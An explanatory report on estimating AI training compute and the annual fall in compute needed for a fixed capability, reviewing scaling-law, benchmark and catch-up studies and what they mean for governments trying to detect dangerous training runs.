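# How fast the computing power needed to train dangerous AI is falling, and what that does to detection

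## How training compute is measured and why smaller training runs are harder to detect

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as one multiplication. It matters to governments because using large amounts of it leaves traces. To perform 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), a developer needs many specialised chips, enough power to run them and the money for both, all of which other people can notice.

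The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability keeps falling as algorithms, data and training methods improve. Published estimates of the reduction range from about 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. A training run that fills a large data centre today will fit in a smaller one later. If some models are dangerous enough that governments want to know who is training them, their ability to find out will depend heavily on how long that training stays large enough to detect.

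### Counting the operations

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist mostly of parameters, or weights. These are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for example by having it imitate good answers or by rewarding correct ones. Inference is running the finished model, such as to answer a user's question.

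The standard estimate of pretraining compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and it needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and so for the whole run:

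C ≈ 6 × N × D

Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives a training compute of 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *Apertus* (2025), about 7 per cent higher.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of parameters each token uses. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to the model Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what the full parameter count would suggest. An estimate from pretraining tokens also leaves out post-training compute, and developers publish little about how much they use.

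An inspector who knows nothing about a model's design can instead estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they sustained. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes both methods. The Commission's guidelines on AI models include an example of each, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. One example calculates 7.5 × 10²² FLOP from 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and the other calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP from 370,000 hours of chip time.

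### From FLOP to chips

The chip in the second example is the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor commonly used as a unit for comparing clusters. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that speeds up networks with a particular pattern of zeros in them. An architecture guide from NVIDIA (2022) gives preliminary speeds that are exactly twice as high with sparsity as without it, so ordinary training can reach at most about 989 trillion operations per second.

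Large training runs use under half of a chip's maximum speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, each sustaining 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, or 38 to 43 per cent of the maximum. Smaller runs can use a larger share. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 558 trillion, or 56 per cent.

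A reasonable estimate for an H100 in a large training run is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could do this with 29,000 H100s in 100 days, or use 2,900 and take nearly three years.

### How the requirement falls

Efficiency progress is the fall over time in the training compute that a fixed capability needs. Call the requirement at some starting date C₀. If it shrinks by the same factor g every year, then after t years it is:

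C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If the annual efficiency factor, g, is 3, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start needs 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ a year after that. Training it in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s at the start, 9,600 after one year and 3,200 after two.

Some researchers instead give a halving time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, or 7.6 months for g = 3.

| Annual efficiency factor (g) | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall |
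|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |

Errors in g, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, compound quickly. Over five years, a g of 2 cuts the requirement 32-fold, a g of 3 cuts it 243-fold, and a g of 10 cuts it 100,000-fold.

Researchers usually call all this "algorithmic progress". An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that the name is probably a misnomer, because much of the gain seems to come from better data. The essay also explains effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If g = 3, a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP two years after that date has 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, because methods from the reference date would have needed nine times as much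 arithmetic to get the same result.

The formula makes the strong assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Some methods are scale-dependent and save more as runs get bigger. To the extent that progress came from those methods, a rate measured on the largest models may overstate how quickly compute needs are falling for someone working with a few hundred chips, which is the case that worries designers of monitoring schemes.

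Chips are also getting cheaper, which lowers the cost of a training run without reducing the number of operations it needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumed that performance per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 1.49 times a year since 2023. With g = 3 and the newer hardware figure, the chip cost of a fixed capability falls about 4.5 times a year, while its FLOP count falls 3 times. A rule written in FLOP therefore has to be updated only for efficiency progress, although what a small group can afford depends on both trends.

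### Catching up and pushing ahead

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates two questions about how fast efficiency is improving. One is about catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has first reached it. For example, we can ask how long it takes for another model to match the first with a tenth of the compute. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can try to estimate this.

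Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. It is much harder to measure. Measuring a decade of progress would require knowing how well the old methods would have done with today's compute, and nobody has run them at that scale. Researchers estimate this by training a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolating to larger ones.

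There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be quicker. A developer who comes second already knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. But Scher also gives a reason to expect the opposite. If extra compute improves frontier models less and less, a better algorithm may improve them as much as an enormous amount of extra compute would.

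Catch-up is the more relevant rate for detection because the worry is that someone with few chips will reach a level that a large developer reached earlier with many. But the measured rates include gains from distillation, which needs a stronger model to copy from. If an international ban stopped everyone short of some level, no such model would exist, and the compute needed to reach that level might fall more slowly than the measured rates suggest.

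### Dangerous is a fixed level

A dangerous capability here means a fixed level of ability to cause mass harm or to help someone cause it. The standard example is help with biological weapons. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

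*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines dangerous AI more broadly. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. The paper's term "catastrophically dangerous" covers systems that could do catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build systems that could, or be modified to do either. AI would meet this broader definition sooner, because a model that speeds up AI research may qualify long before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

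The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time, while the compute used to train the best models rises. The help a novice would need to make a pathogen is a fixed level, because it doesn't change when a better model comes out. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable at any given date, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. If that growth continues for two more years and g = 3, the best models will use 25 times as much compute as today's best, while a model equal to today's best will need only a ninth as much.

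A regulator who wants to find the leading models can raise the cutoff as those models use more compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds this way, and they think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger has to lower the cutoff every year, and the number of developers above it will tend to grow.

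Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous AI. Barnett concedes that there is no established way to measure whether a particular system has crossed the danger threshold, and that people may learn where the threshold was only after passing it. Any estimate of when dangerous training will fit on a small cluster must therefore start from a proxy, such as the compute used to train one of today's frontier models.

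### What there is to see

Training is the natural stage to monitor because it is much larger than any later stage. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one can reliably prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. If a government misses the training run, it has to look for the few chips running the model.

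Training runs for leading models are currently easy to detect. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Acquiring the resources to build one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A few factories make nearly all the high-end chips, so the purchases leave records. Electricity use is another sign. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. At that ratio, the 29,000 in the earlier example need about 35 megawatts.

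All of these signs shrink along with the compute. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024 if efficiency tripled each year. Power use drops faster still, because chips also do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year. Even a fairly large run can blend in with other users of electricity. Six megawatts is roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and about 500 data centres around the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them presumably doing nothing related to AI. At g = 3, the run that needs 29,000 H100s today would need 5,000 in about 19 months. Scher and Thiergart conclude that power use would probably not reveal a cluster of that size, at least when a government is trying to hide it. They would rather track the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

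Chip tracking also needs a minimum cluster size, because no scheme can follow every small group of chips. Barnett points out that efficiency progress undermines such a regime in two ways. A dangerous run in a monitored data centre can fall below the compute threshold, though governments can respond by lowering the threshold. The same run also eventually fits on an unmonitored cluster, where a lower threshold doesn't help because nobody is checking. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, which would cost more and be more intrusive. In Barnett's limiting case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible.

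## Statistical estimates from hundreds of past models

Most published rates of efficiency progress come from records of models that developers built for other reasons. Researchers collect each model's date, size and test scores, estimate how much of the improvement came from models getting bigger, and count the rest as efficiency progress. This method is inexpensive and can cover a decade of history. But nobody designed the data to measure efficiency progress, so the results depend heavily on which equation the researchers fit.

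*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made an early estimate by direct measurement. It used as its fixed capability the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. The two OpenAI researchers trained newer designs, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that score. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the number needed had halved every 16 months, an annual efficiency factor of about 1.7.

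Even this simple measurement depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain.

A bigger problem, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, is that the rate depends on the level of performance one picks. New designs look only slightly better at an easy level, which old designs can reach with a little extra compute, but enormously better at a hard level that old designs might never reach with any realistic amount of compute. They calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold with the choice. They instead fitted a single equation to more than a hundred vision models of different dates and sizes, and found that the compute requirement halved every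 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8.

### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to language models. Their estimate that the computing power needed falls roughly threefold a year became the standard figure. They collected more than 400 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. For 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they found all four inputs the equation needs: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and test score.

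The score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. Lower is better. The starting point is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from having too little data. The exponents α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as the model and its dataset grow.

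Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues then let both terms shrink with time as well:

L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−λt) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−μt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The rates λ and μ describe how much better a model of fixed size, trained on a fixed amount of data, performs each year. If both were zero, all progress would come from scale.

Getting from this to an annual efficiency factor takes one more step. With better methods, N can fall by a factor of e^(λ/α) each year without raising the parameter term, and D can fall by e^(μ/β) without raising the data term. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it can fall by the product of the two:

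g = e^(λ/α + μ/β)

The fitted values are 0.068 for α, 0.040 for β, 0.004 for λ and 0.036 for μ. The exponent is therefore 0.06 + 0.90, or 0.96, and g is about 2.6. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data. The median halving time was 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3).

Nearly all the gain in that sum comes from the data term, but this split is uncertain because neither λ nor μ is reliably different from zero. When one rises in a refit, the other tends to fall, so their combined effect is much steadier than either part. The equation also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

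The result holds up fairly well when the equation changes. The team tried about 90 versions, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. They set E to zero in most versions because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. As a cruder check, they looked at how much compute later models used to match three older ones. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. They found no strong evidence that progress had sped up during the period, but they had too little data to detect a modest change.

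### How much of the progress came from compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from scale and how much from better algorithms. For pairs of old and new models, they used the fitted equation to swap in the new model's size, data and algorithms one at a time. The effect of each swap depends on the order, so they averaged over all orders. Scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

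Algorithms account for a smaller share of the improvement between more recent pairs of models. In the version of the paper that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, better algorithms explain 24 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only 7 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The introduction of the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, was equivalent to using about 9.6 times as much compute, or to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

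Algorithms account for a small share of the progress because developers increased the computing power they used even faster than they improved their methods. The computing power needed to match an old model still fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, so detecting small training runs remains a problem.

### The interval got wider

The estimate has become less certain since the preprint. Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, found a bug in the code. According to an Epoch AI newsletter essay by Anson Ho, the paper's first author, the bug didn't change the numbers very much.

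Updating the data made more difference to the uncertainty. In the conference version, the preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling all the main versions of the equation gives 7.5 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 22.5. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the fast end, which they include for transparency. Ho's essay keeps the central estimate of 3 times a year but gives an interval of 1.5 to 64.

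Other work often uses narrower ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, says that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, which closely matches the preprint's interval. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the preprint's 4.5 to 14.3 months, pooled with other estimates including Erdil and Besiroglu's. The same research, on updated data, is compatible with a factor of 1.5 a year and with factors far above 6, which matters for any monitoring scheme planned around a factor of 3.

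### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is also very different from the abilities that worry governments. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding or mathematics, are hard to use instead because the best models get nearly everything right on most of them within a year or two, which is too short a period to measure a trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks together. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, related by:

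score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared if other models were scored on both of their benchmarks. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to zero. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 on its high setting has 2.65.

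Neither dates nor compute go into the capability numbers. They come in afterwards, in a second equation:

capability = k × ln F + b

F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the team used Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Meta trained several sizes within each family with the same recipe, so differences in capability should reflect compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The paper's main estimate is that a developer who wanted a year's worth of that improvement from compute alone would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute.

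It depends heavily on k, as the results for the separate families show. The team also tried several other methods.

| Method | Annual efficiency factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| k from Llama 2 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| k averaged over the three families (main estimate) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
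| One regression on compute and date together | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

Llama 3.1 gives such a high rate because its larger models gained relatively little from their extra compute. If extra compute helps little, better methods must explain most of the improvement over the years. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of this result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

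Using every model with a compute estimate provides much more data, but it leads to underestimating how fast the required compute is falling. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all of them makes compute look more useful than it is. Including the release date in the regression is meant to separate the two effects, but they are still hard to tell apart because compute and methods improved together.

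For the direct comparison, the team picked a narrow band of capability and looked for models in it that used less compute than any before them. Across ten such bands, the compute needed fell by a median of 10 times a year, but overlapping bands gave rates as far apart as 10 and 300 times a year. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar approach and estimates 16 to 60 times a year. Short gaps between models can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If compute fell that fast every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

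The main estimate follows the most capable models, but a group with few chips would care more about the models that use compute most efficiently. When the team tracked the highest values of b at each date, the central estimate rose from 6× a year to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

These differences decide whether detection is possible. If a training run needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days, a run with the same result three years later would need about 1,500 chips if the required computing power falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, about 130 if it falls by a factor of 6, and 4 if it falls by a factor of 20. A government could plausibly find 1,500 chips in one place, but it has little hope of finding 4.

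### A check using the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability in a more practical way. They used the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task that an AI can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Their calculation, with all growth rates in natural logarithms, is:

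efficiency growth = (time horizon growth ÷ elasticity) − training compute growth

The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. The estimate of about 0.45 comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.45 gives about 2.6, the growth rate of effective compute needed to produce that trend. If actual training compute grows 4-fold a year, a rate of 1.39, efficiency accounts for the remaining 1.2 or so, an annual factor of about 3.4. Using their actual data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.5, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 37.

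This agrees well with the standard figure, and unlike that figure it includes gains from post-training. But the support is weak, because the elasticity comes from only two model families, and for Qwen the researchers had to infer time horizons from benchmark scores. They urge caution about applying the elasticity to other models.

### Are all developers equally good?

The equation of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues makes the quality of methods depend only on the date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. Such differences can distort the estimates if they are related to the size of each developer's training runs, and developers choose that size after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

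The resulting error can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation can't represent their better methods and attributes the effect to data. It then overestimates the value of data and underestimates efficiency progress. If instead a developer with excellent methods takes the lead with a modest training run and stops there, while a competitor makes up for worse methods with more data, the equation underestimates the value of data and overestimates efficiency progress.

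Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. With a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93 per cent when they tended to be used with less (−0.5). The exact estimates depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimate of efficiency growth is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fitted value was 0.04. Efficiency growth depends on μ divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the exponential growth rate is about nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the annual factor from 2.7 to about 1.1. At that rate, a run that needs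 29,000 H100s today would still need nearly 10,000 in ten years, and small clusters would hardly be a concern.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass. The two values of β could differ for other reasons, including one that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already suggested: about 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which exponents are hard to tell apart. Still, Ho accepts in his Epoch AI essay that the assumption is "clearly false" and calls the objection potentially devastating.

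A true rate as low as 1.1 still seems unlikely. The main *Rosetta Stone* estimate (6) and the time-horizon estimate (3.5) both measure the value of compute within model families, where the methods stay the same, so this error can't distort that step. But within the Llama 3 family, Meta trained every size of model on the same data, so the larger ones may have gained less than they would have with more data. That would understate the value of compute and overstate the rate of efficiency progress. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this and still got 3.5.

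*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from advantages that belong to particular ones. The shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, while the compute used to train the leading models grew almost 5,000-fold. The compute needed to reach a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. For detection, this means that a small group that obtained the best developer's methods could save far more compute than the average trend implies, while a group without them might be years behind. The paper's findings suggest that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

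### Small runs and hidden compute

The main equations also don't account for methods whose benefit depends on the scale of training. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), that makes the standard model wrong, because progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own results. Extrapolating their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. They say their work provides no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones.

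The compute figures are the other weak point. The 2024 study avoided most of the guesswork by using published parameter counts and dataset sizes, but it had to leave out any model whose developer didn't publish them. The *Rosetta Stone* estimates use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, which for many recent models are estimates made outside the company that developed the model.

A constant error cancels out when one compares dates, but an error that grows from year to year is a serious problem. If the compute estimates were right for models from two years ago but three times too low for today's, today's models would look three times more efficient than they are, and a true rate of 3.5 times a year would look like 6 times a year.

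Distillation can cause this kind of error because the usual count includes the compute for the new model but not for the stronger model that produced its training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed the distilled models they knew about, but developers often don't disclose the practice, and the team thinks even OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Putting the known distilled models back in changed the estimate only from 6 to 5, but that comparison doesn't measure how much compute went into models whose distillation nobody has disclosed.

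Undisclosed post-training compute adds to the uncertainty. Ho's best guess for all training compute, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

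## Tracking the cheapest model to reach each capability level

The regressions described so far need an equation to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. A more direct way to measure catch-up progress is to track the least compute needed to reach a given test score. An analyst lists the models that reached the score in order of release and keeps only those that needed less training compute than every earlier one. The analyst then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. If the line drops by a factor of ten in a year, the annual efficiency factor at that score is 10.

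Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, applies this method to models released from 2023 to 2025. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averaged ten widely used benchmarks. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections by Scher. The main results use only compute estimates labelled "confident" or "likely".

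### One level worked through

For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, passed a score of 60 with about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. On 29 September, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which passed that score with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training compute needed to reach that score had fallen by a factor of 1.3 in 55 days. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of 1.3^(365/55), or about 5.7, in a year.

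Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Its compute estimate is too uncertain for the main results, but it is roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times what gpt-oss-120b needed 27 days later. Annualising that single step implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10²⁷ a year, and a line through all three models implies a factor of 145 million. These rates are so high because xAI used far more compute than the score required, not because training methods improved a hundredfold in four weeks.

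### From twelve lines to one number

Scher fitted a line at every fifth point on the index, from 5 to 60.

| Minimum score | Record-setting models | First and last record | Fall in compute per year | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× | 9 |
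| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× | 0 |

The median rate of decline is 16 times a year, which is a halving time of 2.9 months. The figure in the title, 60 times a year, is rounded from 57, a weighted average of the slopes with weights that Scher chose by judgement. Without the row for a score of 45, the weighted average drops to about 25 while the median hardly changes, so the median is the safer summary.

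The twelve rates are also far from independent, because a model that scores 45 counts towards every lower level too. Five of the lines end on the same day in September 2025. Four of them start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, because the dataset has no compute estimates for earlier, weaker models. GPT-4 was surely not the first model to score 5, so the line for that level probably starts from too much compute and falls too steeply. Scher gave the two lowest levels less weight partly for this reason.

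Scher's own forecast is lower than the title suggests. After weighing these results against other research, he expects catch-up progress by a factor of about 20 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Two years later, the run that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 73 chips at Scher's central rate, 7,250 at the bottom of the interval and less than one at the top. Barnett describes published estimates as ranging from a factor of 3 to 60 a year and takes the upper end from Scher's weighted average. A monitoring scheme planned around that range would therefore have an upper end about three times the rate Scher himself expects.

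Scher also made his forecast testable. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index, and he predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's training compute. His 80 per cent interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. A commenter who had criticised the method at length predicted 3 × 10²³, or about a thirteenth. The two predictions were closer than the argument suggested, although the commenter expected the test scores to overstate the real improvement.

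### A check with two Qwen models

As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, calculating the training compute for each by hand. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, did better on the tests with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much. If the required compute falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold fall should take 7.1 months. The fall between these two models is equivalent to about 47-fold a year.

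Scher also compared the two base models, the versions that exist before post-training, and found them very close in ability. The saving was therefore already there after pretraining, rather than coming from the newer model's training in step-by-step reasoning, which the older model did not have.

This makes a rate in the tens believable for one developer over one short period, but it only weakly supports the general trend. Scher chose the two models partly because they were near the record for compute efficiency when they came out, so they will tend to fall near a line drawn through record-setting models.

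### How much depends on single models

Ho, Denain and colleagues called their own version of this method quite unreliable because they had too little data. Scher replies that their preferred estimate has the same problem, since its crucial step uses only 12 models from three families. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't make tracking the cheapest model more reliable.

The commenter was less concerned about the small sample than about how much the answers varied with choices that should make little difference. Scher's own robustness test supports this concern for some levels. He removed one record-setter at a time, replaced it with other models where they qualified, and refitted the line. At a score of 20, which has eight record-setters, the rate stayed between about 8x and 33x a year. At a score of 10, which has three, it ranged from 1.15x to 10,000,000x a year.

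The commenter first blamed the result on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that the drop in the average was still big for removing two data points.

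Grok 3 is an example of the problem. In February 2025 it became the first model in the dataset to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Without Grok 3, the rate of decline in compute at that level is still more than 3,000 times a year, so one inefficient model can't be the whole explanation.

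Missing data probably made Grok 3 look more important than it was. OpenAI's o1 would have reached the same capability level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but it had no good public compute estimate and Scher decided against making one. Missing data can also hide efficient models at the other end of a trend line, which would make progress look too slow. The commenter thought this second effect was usually larger.

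Errors in the compute figures are more likely to make the estimated decline too fast than too slow. The method picks the model that appears to have used the least compute, so an estimate ten times too low can set a record, while one ten times too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis found a decline of about 200 times a year because of mistakes in the entries for a couple of small models. Correcting those helped, but less obvious errors of the same kind could remain.

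The commenter suggested giving two rates, one for catching up with developers that use compute wastefully and another for catching up with efficient ones. This would be useful for monitoring because when a later developer matches a wasteful training run, much of the saving comes from cutting waste, which can happen only once. A regulator who measured the fall in training compute from Grok 3 and projected it forward would wrongly expect the same saving every year.

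### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can also train a model on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, which raises its scores more than it improves its abilities on other tasks. If newer models have had more of this training, they will reach a given score with less compute even if nobody has found a more efficient way to produce the underlying ability.

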